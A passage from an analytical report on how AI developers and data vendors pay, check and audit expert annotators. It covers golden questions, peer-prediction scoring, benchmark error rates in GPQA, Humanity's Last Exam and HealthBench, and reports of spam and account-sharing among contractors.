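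Repeated questions also work best when careless annotators guess at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pick it again and get a perfect consistency score. Swapping the order of the two answers catches people who always choose the one on the left, but not those who follow length or formatting. A physician with a firm but mistaken belief about a drug interaction also passes. An expert who spent twenty minutes on a case will probably remember it, so the method suits quick comparisons better than long ones.

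### Golden questions chosen by a reward model

Golden questions avoid the problem of contested items, but they have to look like ordinary tasks. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues tested whether this resemblance matters in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific.

Each annotator saw nine pairs of model answers to dubious requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions, the two comparisons in the test data on which a reward model was most certain. Half of the annotators saw the golden questions unchanged, and the other half saw them with an added sentence that identified the question as an attention check and specified which response to select. Survey researchers often use such instructions to catch people who aren't reading.

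Everyone received a base payment and could earn a bonus of half that amount by getting both golden questions right. The researchers then compared how well people did on the other seven questions, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

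The disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators better than the explicit instructions did. An explicit instruction mostly tests whether someone has read the prompt, and a person can follow it without judging either answer. In one check, the instruction told annotators to select the more harmful response, which gave advice on humiliating a former partner online. Someone who skipped the prompt but judged the two responses well would have failed that check.

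However, the two gaps differ by about four points, or 0.3 of a question per person, which could easily be chance with 45 people in each group. The experiment also tested only detection, not whether a bonus tied to golden questions makes anyone more careful, since both groups could earn the same bonus.

Liu and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions. A set that small loses its value once annotators learn to recognize it. Choosing questions by certainty also excludes those a reward model is unsure about, which are often the reason a developer hires experts. An annotator who does well on obvious safety questions may still skim a difficult diagnosis.

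### Paying annotators for agreeing with each other

If no stored answer exists, a vendor can compare annotators with each other. The simplest way is to pay them when they agree, but then an annotator can lose pay for answering honestly. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why with an example that also works for two physicians, Ana and Ben, who check the same model answer.

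Suppose half of the model's answers are sound and half contain a subtle error. Physicians rate sound answers as sound 85% of the time and faulty answers as sound 45% of the time. Two physicians, Ana and Ben, rate the same answer, and Ana finds an error. The answer is therefore probably faulty, but the error is easy to miss, so Ben still has a 54% chance of rating the answer sound. If the vendor pays Ana $1 when her rating matches Ben's, she expects 54 cents for hiding the error and 46 cents for reporting it.

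Peer prediction, the method that Miller and colleagues propose, pays Ana for how well her report predicts Ben's. The vendor uses her report to calculate the chance of each report Ben might make. If she reports an error, it gives a 54% chance that Ben says "sound". If she says "sound", it gives 71%. It then pays her according to the probability it had given to whatever Ben in fact reported. One suitable rule is

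payment = $20 + $10 × ln(that probability)

| Ana's report | Ben says "sound" | Ben says "faulty" | Ana's average if she found an error | Ana's average if she found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | $13.76 | $12.33 | $13.09 | $13.35 |
| "Sound" | $16.60 | $7.57 | $12.41 | $13.99 |

Ana now does best by reporting what she found in either case. If she hides an error, the vendor makes a confident prediction that Ben will say "sound", and she loses a lot when he doesn't. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic herself, but she has to trust the vendor to do it correctly and Ben to be honest.

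The weak point is the assumption that Ben is honest. If both physicians call every answer sound without reading it, each earns $16.60 every time, compared with an average of $13.68 for honest work. Neither would gain by being the only honest one, so blind agreement is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behavior. Honest work is also an equilibrium.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fix this by deducting the agreement that the pair would reach through habit. They look at how often each annotator says "sound" on other tasks and calculate how often two people with those habits would agree by chance. The score for a task is

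score = (1 if they agree, 0 if they don't) − (chance of agreeing by habit)

If Ana and Ben call every answer sound, they always agree, but their habits alone would produce the same agreement, so they score zero. They also average zero if they flip coins. If half of the answers are faulty and both physicians judge 90% of answers correctly, they agree 82% of the time. Their habits alone would produce 50% agreement, so their average score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays annotators more. If there is a small chance that Ben is a trusted colleague who always works honestly, full effort and honest reporting becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

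The average score shrinks as errors become rare. The same two physicians average 0.115 when one answer in ten is faulty, and 0.013 when one in a hundred is. If careful reading takes effort worth $2, the vendor has to pay about $17 per point at the first error rate and $158 at the second, compared with $6 in the earlier example. The average payment stays at $2, but at the lowest error rate a single disagreement would cost Ana $158. Few annotators would accept such a gamble, and errors in strong models' answers are likely to be this rare. The proof also assumes that annotators don't know who their partner is, which a vendor with eight specialists in a narrow field may struggle to ensure.

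### How people play peer prediction

Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on peer prediction in *Trick or Treat* (2014). They recruited about 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks each child which candy they got and pays them based on how the children's claims compare.

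The players acted as the children in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could see a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds but couldn't talk.

Under one payment rule, a player earned an average of $0.91 a round if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone claimed M&M's. By the end, everyone was claiming M&M's in about 46% of the games, and only 5% had settled on honesty. Gao and colleagues then paid the same for agreement on either candy. This time 36% of the games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and fewer than 4% settled on honesty.

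Two more complicated rules gave little or no reward for unanimous claims. They almost eliminated blind agreement, but players didn't settle on honesty in any game. Many players seemed to choose more or less at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the rule rewarded.

A final group received $0.90 a round whatever they said. Two-thirds of these players told the truth in every round.

The result counts against peer prediction but doesn't apply directly to annotation. The players got their information just by looking at a candy, whereas an annotator has to work for it, and flat pay gives no reason to do that work. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit settings in which honesty takes much more effort than strategic play. The flat-pay group also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so payment was not the only difference. *Putting Peer Prediction Under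 the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real buyer would have good reason to do.

Later evidence is mixed. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) reports that peer prediction did about as well as prediction markets on a polling platform. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes a later forecasting trial in which every group did worse than a random guesser, so the trial could hardly show which payment was best. None of these tests involved professionals judging long answers.

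### When the expert is right and the check is wrong

All of these audits except repeated questions reward conformity. An expert who correctly disagrees with the golden answer, the reviewer or the majority loses money or access to the project, even though this is the judgment the developer most needs.

A few wrong golden answers are enough to cause this. In the earlier example of 20 golden questions with a pass mark of 18, a fully careful annotator passes 92% of the time. If two of the 20 stored answers are wrong, the same person passes only 43% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 16 raises this to 95%, but gives annotators less reason to be careful. Automatic selection of golden questions can let in such wrong answers. Liu and colleagues compared a reward model with human choices and found that, in most datasets, it matched more than 90% of them on the most certain tenth of the items.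 This leaves room for a few percent of disputed answers, and the researchers suggest that human experts screen the candidates.

A reviewer who judges an item independently will often miss a subtle error that the expert caught, and so mark the expert wrong. A reviewer who reads the expert's explanation first can check the point directly, which makes it safer for the expert to object honestly. But that reviewer is also easier to persuade with a confident, false explanation.

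The hardest case is an error that most experts miss. In the earlier example, only three in ten physicians would catch a dosing error, so paying for plain agreement rewards them for hiding it. Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction reverses the incentive. If physicians flag only 5% of answers overall, a 30% chance that a colleague flags this one is unusually high. Reporting the error then adds, on average, half a point more to a physician's total score than hiding it does. The deduction doesn't protect an expert who is the only one to catch an error, because colleagues are no more likely to flag that answer than any other.

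*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method that protects minority views in a similar way. Each person gives an answer and predicts what others will say, and the highest scores go to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. But Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the method needs many people to answer each question. A vendor may have only two or three experts for each. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), telling workers about this method was one of the two successful incentives in the experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, along with the penalty for disagreement.

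Experiments support the worry about conformity, though none has tested it on expert annotators. The Halloween game is direct evidence that people will set aside accurate private information when agreement pays more. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2021) tested punishment and reward separately in a laboratory experiment on factual judgments, tastes in art and a creative task. The possibility of punishment by others made people conform, while the possibility of reward made them deviate. Expert annotators can be punished by removal from a project, but vendors seldom reward an annotator for being the only one to find an error. Annotators therefore probably face more pressure to conform than to dissent.

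In laboratory studies of herding, however, people who see others' choices before making their own tend to trust their own information too much, and contradict it only when following others pays well enough. Professional pride may make experts even more stubborn. The pressure to conform is therefore likely to be weak when disagreeing costs an annotator a few cents and strong when it could end several weeks of work.

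Conformity also hides mistakes that many annotators share. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Jurca and colleagues, 2014) reports that a bonus called the peer truth serum corrected such biases on Mechanical Turk and raised accuracy by up to 80%. This suggests that a well-designed payment can get people to avoid a common error, at least on simple tasks.

A vendor could also pay a reward for any error that a later check confirms. The check matters because workers who were paid for each dip they marked in the planet-search experiment marked more false ones. An inexpensive way to check is to send only disagreements to a third expert, who doesn't know which answer came from whom or which one the vendor had stored. If two experts judge 1,000 comparisons and disagree on 200, the third judges only a fifth of the total. But if each of the first two has an independent 30%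 chance of noticing a subtle error, both will miss it about half the time, so it won't reach the third.

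## Error and agreement rates in published expert datasets

AI developers rarely publish the results of their quality checks, so outsiders cannot see how often the experts who helped train a frontier model disagreed or made mistakes. The best substitute is a few public datasets whose creators described who the experts were, what they earned and how others checked their work.

Most of these datasets are benchmarks, which researchers use to test models rather than train them. But they draw on similar professionals and tasks, such as writing questions that models fail or grading answers against a rubric. Their creators also knew that anyone could download the data and look for mistakes. Vendors who deliver private files don't face that scrutiny, so unchecked commercial work may well be worse.

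An error rate is the share of items with a wrong stored answer or a defective question. A disagreement rate is the share of items on which experts differ. Because counting errors requires someone who knows the right answers, most published figures are disagreement rates, even when people quote them as error rates.

### GPQA

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues published in 2023. Experts wrote the questions, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer each one and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question once before a third expert tried it. Three skilled non-experts, all specialists in other fields, then tried it with full access to the web. They spent more than 35 minutes per question on average and could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

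The writers earned bonuses when the other experts got a question right and when the non-experts got it wrong. If the recorded answer was wrong, the non-experts would be marked wrong, but the experts usually would be too, so the writer would lose part of the bonus. The writers therefore had a financial reason to make each question difficult and to make sure it had one defensible answer.

Across all the questions, the experts chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, according to LabIndex, a site that tracks benchmarks. Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time, so if people who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. Few studies compare experts with other people on the same items. The gap here is wider than it would be on ordinary questions because the question writers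 earned money when the non-experts failed. The non-experts also had to find the answers themselves, whereas an annotator comparing two model answers can at least read the reasoning in each.

Experts gave a different answer from the question's writer 35% of the time. Rein and colleagues read these responses and found that in a quarter of them the expert had acknowledged or described their own mistake. That left 26% of all expert answers in dispute.

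Researchers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of 198 questions. A question qualified if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had clearly made a mistake.

A filter like this can remove most bad questions. Suppose 26% of the original questions had a wrong stored answer, and an expert would choose that wrong answer one time in five. For experts to match the stored answer 65% of the time overall, they must have answered the sound questions correctly 81% of the time. Only about 2% of the questions that both experts "got right" would then have a wrong stored answer. That percentage would be higher if experts tend to have the same misconceptions.

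Some defective questions got through. A Diamond question on quantum computing referred to the "Kraus operators" of a state, although only the processes that act on states have such operators, and one of its formulas was also wrong. The first expert to try the question liked it, and the second pointed out the wording error after the only round of revision had ended. A physicist who later read the question could still work out which option the writer intended.

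LabIndex reports that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. But GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, so it misses only about seven. Either some of the invalid questions have an answer that a good reader can infer, as the one on quantum computing did, or the model has learned to predict the writers' mistakes. The questions have been public for three years, so its training data may also have included some of the answers.

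### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI used different incentives for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

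*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, describes how the questions were selected. Contributors first ran each question through several frontier models. To pass, a short-answer question had to be answered incorrectly by every model, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times, and organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

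Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* mainly checked whether a question was precise, difficult and in the right format. They did not have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Few solutions to graduate-level problems can be verified that quickly, so in practice the accuracy of many answers depended on the question's writer, who stood to gain from its acceptance.

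The test against models also raises the share of questions with mistakes, because nearly every question with a wrong stored answer passes it. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong stored answer and all of them passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. This share grows as models improve, because fewer sound questions pass while the defective ones still do.

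The organizers knew that some mistakes would remain, so they recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The students, organizers and question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organizers then removed or revised other questions with similar faults and repeated the audit on a new sample of 200. The final disagreement rate was 15.4%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way for a sample of that size.

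### FutureHouse's audit and the reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI tools for scientific research, published "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong". It audited the benchmark after testing its own literature-search system on it and noticing answers that looked wrong. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

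One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The dataset's answer was oganesson, of which physicists have made only about five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and does not appear in published surveys of Earth's noble gases. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine can be used after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the dataset's answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant pharmacy standard as allowing one hour for vials but requiring ampules to be used immediately.

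These look like different kinds of fault. The first is a trick question that a specialist could dispute, and someone might write one like it after several ordinary questions had failed to stump the models. The second appears to be a plain misreading of a standard, and would be dangerous in a chatbot that pharmacists relied on. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to stump models for many of the confusing questions.

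Phan and colleagues responded by commissioning their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%. Counting every question with at least one dissenting expert would have raised the rate to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. In several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Phan and colleagues also point out that some questions rest on the contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search cannot confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

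The first argument is good, because an auditor who fails to find support for an answer has not shown that it is wrong. But the procedure also let writers defend their own questions, and a persuasive writer could save a bad one. The defense about laboratory experience is weaker, because an answer that nobody else can verify is a poor basis for grading a model. Even by the lower figure, nearly one in five of these questions remained in dispute after the prizes and reviews.

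Scale AI had already extended its request for corrections into a bug bounty that paid people for reporting serious errors. FutureHouse released a vetted set of 149 biology and chemistry questions. The organizers have also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting and extending.

The largest revision so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team had outside experts check every question, compared the stored answers with repeated attempts by several models, and let internal experts decide. They passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions corrected only formatting or the explanation that came with the answer, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

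A better estimate comes from how much the revisions raised the models' scores. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those with a revised question or answer. A 38-point gain on the revised questions produces a 10-point gain overall only if they make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a defect serious enough for the team to revise the question or answer, though some of these revisions, too, were to notation.

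The error rate was high in biology and medicine, where the reviewers judged 38% of the stored answers invalid among questions that did not pass the first check. If questions in this category passed at the average rate, 28% of all its stored answers were invalid, very close to FutureHouse's estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as part of their evidence, which may have biased some corrections toward those answers.

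### Which incentive worked better

The two designs treat a defective question very differently. The table shows what usually happens to three kinds of question.

| Question | Other experts choose the stored answer | Non-experts fail | Models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and hard | Usually | Usually | Often |
| Sound and easy to look up | Usually | Seldom | Seldom |
| Wrong stored answer | Seldom | Usually | Nearly always |

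GPQA paid writers the most for questions that were both sound and hard. HLE screened out questions that models answered correctly, so a question with a wrong answer key could pass as easily as a brilliant one. Only reviewers, who had limited time, could tell the two apart.

| Questions | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, all | Expert answers that differ from the writer's | 35% |
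| GPQA, all | The same, without experts' acknowledged mistakes | 26% |
| GPQA Diamond | Questions that may be invalid (LabIndex, citing Epoch AI) | 8% |
| HLE, all public questions | Disagreement after discussion | 15.4% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement among several reviewers | 18% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | At least one dissenting reviewer | 25% |
| HLE, text-only biology and chemistry | Answers that published research contradicts (FutureHouse) | 29% |
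| HLE, text-only | Revised question or answer (calculated from Zhai and colleagues) | About 26% |

GPQA Diamond has the lowest rate, but the writers' bonus may not be the reason. Before filtering, experts still disputed about a quarter of GPQA's answers, even though the writers knew that other experts would try their questions and that the bonus depended on the results. The rate fell when Rein and colleagues removed 348 of the 546 questions. Writers may have been bad at judging which of their questions other experts could answer, in which case a larger bonus would not have helped much.

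GPQA and HLE cost similar amounts per question. GPQA cost about $120,000, or $220 for each original question, not counting the researchers' salaries. HLE's prizes came to $200 for each public question, not counting the cost of reviewers or staff. But Rein and colleagues spent much of their money on having five other people try each question, while the HLE prizes went entirely to writers. Rein has said that a question typically takes half an hour to write and a quarter of an hour for each expert to try, so two expert checks take as long as the writing. A vendor that wants reliable questions should probably expect to pay for at least as much checking as writing, and to discard much of what it buys.

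The comparison has other weaknesses. GPQA covers three sciences, while HLE is 41% mathematics and includes questions about local customs and ancient inscriptions. HLE's contributors wrote questions to challenge stronger models, and harder questions are harder to check. Randomly assigning the two incentives to similar experts would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

GPQA's bonus also penalizes writers whose correct answers would surprise most of their colleagues, an effect that the error rates don't show. Annotators face the same pressure to conform when vendors pay them for agreement. HLE's contributors were free to use unpublished findings, and some of the questions that reviewers disputed may be among the dataset's most valuable.

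High error rates also occur in datasets that don't come from prize contests. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that Epoch AI used AI to help review FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard problems by professional mathematicians, and found that about 42% of the original problems needed correction or removal. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. The FrontierMath review also suggests a cheap way for vendors to check work that has definite answers. AI systems can now find mistakes that expert authors and reviewers missed, and a person has to check only the questions the AI flags.

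### Physicians in HealthBench

Much expert feedback concerns answers that can be better or worse in several ways, unlike most questions in GPQA and HLE, which have one right answer. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the largest public example of such feedback in medicine. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the criteria include factual accuracy, following instructions and sending a patient to more urgent care when necessary.

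OpenAI also had physicians, usually two per case, judge whether a model's answer met a specific criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes 29,511 of these cases, judged by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was lowest, at 19.2%, for whether an answer expressed the right amount of uncertainty. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for whether the model had asked for the context it needed.

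Much of the physicians' 77.5% agreement rate could arise by chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did this at random would agree on about 65% of cases. The physicians' Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.36. This figure is approximate because a few cases had three to five judges. The American crowd workers who judged news articles in the study by Maddalena and colleagues scored 0.50 against their reference grades, but their judgments were combined by majority vote and their task was easier.

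The physicians also had the fairly narrow task of deciding whether an answer met a criterion that someone else had already written. Judging the whole answer would give them more to disagree about, including how much each criterion should count. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, criticizes HealthBench's weighting because the physicians chose the point values without giving a transparent reason for ranking one element above another.

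Point values can change a grade a good deal. In the earlier chest pain rubric, an answer that called for an ambulance in plain language but didn't ask about other symptoms earned 7 of 10 points. If a second physician assigned 6 points instead of 3 to asking about symptoms, the same answer would earn 7 of 13, or 54% instead of 70%. The two physicians could agree on every criterion and still produce quite different training rewards.

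ClinConsensus, a benchmark for Chinese medical models, standardizes its rubrics by giving each of its 2,500 cases exactly 30 criteria. An answer that meets too few of them gets no credit, and physicians helped set that threshold. The fixed number of criteria makes scores easier to compare across cases, but it could also lead experts to add weak criteria to simple cases.

### Professionals who grade finished work

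OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on tasks from real occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Industry experts wrote and completed the tasks, and other professionals from the same occupation compared the experts' work with the models' without knowing which was which. These preference comparisons of whole documents resemble the most expensive work that vendors sell. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks and an automated grader.

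The professionals agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. These similar rates don't establish that a developer can save money by replacing the professionals with the software. If the professionals often disagree for good reasons, a grader that always sides with one school of thought could agree with them almost as often and still distort the results. The agreement rate also doesn't show which professional was right when only one of them noticed an error in a spreadsheet.

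### When disagreement is honest

Suppose a 45-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has had mild tightness in his chest since moving furniture the day before. Answer A tells him to go to an emergency department now. Answer B first asks whether it hurts more when he presses on the muscle or when he climbs stairs, and tells him to go at once if he becomes short of breath. Ten emergency physicians read both answers carefully. Six prefer A because a missed heart attack could kill him, and four prefer B because most such patients have a strained muscle and the questions would help identify those who don't. If a vendor picks two of these physicians at random, they will agree 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected if each chose by flipping a coin.

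Suppose ten other physicians compare two answers about a child's medicine, and the longer answer gives a dose ten times too high. All ten skim the answers and choose the longer one, so their agreement is 100%.

A vendor that judged its experts by agreement alone would dismiss the first group and keep the second. The first group's split is also useful to the developer, because it shows that both answers are defensible and that a model shouldn't learn to treat either as clearly wrong. The HealthBench figures are consistent with this, with disagreement above average in emergency referrals and highest in requests for context, where physicians have to weigh the same considerations. Some of the physicians may also have read carelessly, so the figures can't show how much of the disagreement is between careful readers.

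One way to separate mistakes from differences in judgment is to show experts who disagree each other's reasons. An expert who has misread a dose will usually admit it, while one who weighs the risks differently will not change their mind. GPQA and HLE give rough estimates of how often this resolves disagreements. In GPQA, the experts attributed a quarter of their mismatches to their own mistakes. In HLE's review of biology, chemistry and health questions, a fuller procedure with several reviewers reduced the rate of objections from 25% to 18%, a drop of just over a quarter. Most of the disagreement remained in both cases, even though the questions were supposed to have a single right answer.

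Careful experts also make plain mistakes. LabIndex reports that experts answered 81.3% of the Diamond questions correctly, and this figure is inflated because a question was included only if at least one expert answered it correctly. If a vendor used 20 such questions as its golden questions and set the pass mark at 18, as in the earlier example, an expert of this standard would pass only about a quarter of the time. The vendor would reject most of its good physicists and might attribute their failures to a lack of effort.

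### What developers disclose about their own annotators

OpenAI used to publish a lot about the people who trained its models. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), it paid contractors by the hour rather than by the comparison. Researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and judged some of the same summaries themselves. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the disagreement was probably due more to the difficulty of comparing summaries than to careless contractors.

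The 2022 InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, reports agreement rates for two groups of contractors. Those who produced the training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same vendors but not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. The groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't mean that screening made people worse, but it is another reason to distrust agreement as a measure of skill. Most of the contractors who answered a survey thought the pay was fair, though the paper doesn't give the pay rate.

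These contractors were mostly not specialists, and the figures describe models that are now very old. Reports on later models contain much less. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it works with data platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, also from 2025, mentions "human trainers" among its data sources. Neither document gives an hourly rate, a form of pay, an agreement rate or the share of work the company rejected.

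Developers have some reason to withhold details of their annotation work, because competitors could learn from the instructions and the choice of specialists where a laboratory thinks its model is weak. But OpenAI published its figures in 2020 and 2022 without revealing this. A developer could report how often two physicians agreed, how often a third overruled them and whether the physicians earned more by working faster, without releasing any prompts.

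## Evidence of unqualified contractors and AI-written work

Agreement rates and audits mean little if the expert a vendor hired is not the one who did the work. Leaked documents and journalists' investigations describe commercial projects on which contractors lacked the required degree, worked under someone else's name, or had a chatbot write their answers.

### The Bulba Experts program

In 2023 and 2024 Scale AI ran a program called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI systems. Bulba was a code name for Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. The program called for experts in the relevant fields. In June 2025 the magazine Inc. published *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, an investigation that drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes the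 investigation's findings in detail.

According to the documents, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes." Gibberish is easy to spot, but a reviewer has to know the subject to catch wrong information, and AI-generated reasoning can read well and even be correct. Google would therefore probably also have had trouble noticing the spam that reviewers missed.

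Former workers told Inc. that many spammers working as independent contractors through Scale's platforms Remotasks and Outlier were paid because Scale could not catch them all, and that some of those it caught came back. A former manager who approved contributors' work at Remotasks said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also recalled that the team assigning contributors to projects once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Another former worker said the program had "no authentication at the beginning", a remark that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes from the Inc. article. A program that pays for spam and doesn't check degrees leads to adverse selection because it appeals most to people who could not get the job honestly.

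Scale's memos and guidelines called for refusing or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. They also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. These measures were crude because neither tests expertise. A ban on Kenya, for example, would exclude a Kenyan with a doctorate in chemistry but not an American who falsely claimed to have one.

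A Scale spokesperson said the article was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to find and remove spam before customers received any work. The program could therefore have received a lot of spam but delivered little of it to Google. Suppose 30% of submissions are spam and the vendor's checks wrongly reject 5% of honest work. If the checks catch 95% of the spam, about 2% of the delivered work is spam, compared with about 15% if they catch 60%. Scale's statement doesn't include these rates, and the figure of 800 spammers is hard to interpret without knowing how many people worked on the program.

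*The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a commentary on casilli.fr that is very hostile to Scale, cites TechCrunch's report that Meta, a Scale customer, found the company's data substandard within months of investing in it and turned to Mercor and Surge. It also cites a year-long investigation by the outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly credentialed recruits sat idle for months while people on minimal wages did the work. If this is accurate, checking recruits' degrees would not have helped, because the recruits really were experts.

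### The trade in annotator accounts

A country ban also raises the value of accounts registered elsewhere. Those accounts were already valuable because Outlier bases pay on local wages, so a task can earn far more through a Canadian account than a Kenyan one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms. Its reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups under false names and posed as buyers and account owners.

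Some sellers were swindlers. One asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then demanded another $30 and another $50, and never handed it over. Another said he obtained ten accounts a day, which the reporters could not confirm. The number of advertisements is therefore a poor guide to how many accounts have been sold.

The reporters also placed their own advertisement, offering 40% of an Outlier account's earnings to anyone who would do the work on it, and spoke to six interested people in Kenya. One said he was experienced in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and showed them a Canadian account he had used the week before, whose owner gave him half the pay. A second, who specialized in mathematical problems, showed dated images of projects from an Italian account. A third said he managed a team that could handle accounts in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but that Outlier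 had blocked 40 of his accounts.

On such an account, someone other than the credential holder makes the judgments. The qualifying test may have measured the owner's knowledge, and the accuracy record belongs to the account no matter who did the work. If one person works through several accounts, the vendor may even record that person's matching answers as agreement between different annotators.

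Sharing the pay also weakens any bonus. Someone who keeps 40% of the $25 bonus in the earlier pass/fail example gets only $10, so full care is worthwhile only if they value the effort at less than $10, compared with $20 for the original annotator. People in countries with lower wages may well do so. The threat of removal is also weaker, because someone who loses one account can look for another.

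Work submitted under another person's name can still be good. The man with the Canadian account said that other people lost their accounts for submitting poor work, which suggests that he tried to avoid submitting it himself. A Kenyan mathematician may know more mathematics than the Canadian whose name is on the account. But a developer that pays for a licensed physician's judgment has no way to know whether a licensed physician provided it.

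Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires every contributor to pass an identity check, monitors behavior on the platform, and deactivates suspicious accounts. The monitoring matters more, because a sign-up check can't catch an owner who passes it honestly and then hands over the account. Monitoring seems to catch some cases, including the 40 blocked accounts, and an American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had started banning many more people.

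### When raters must judge unfamiliar subjects

Sometimes the company itself gives the work to people without the right expertise. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that contractors rating Gemini's answers for Google through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, could no longer skip questions far outside their knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background who gets a specialized question about cardiology.

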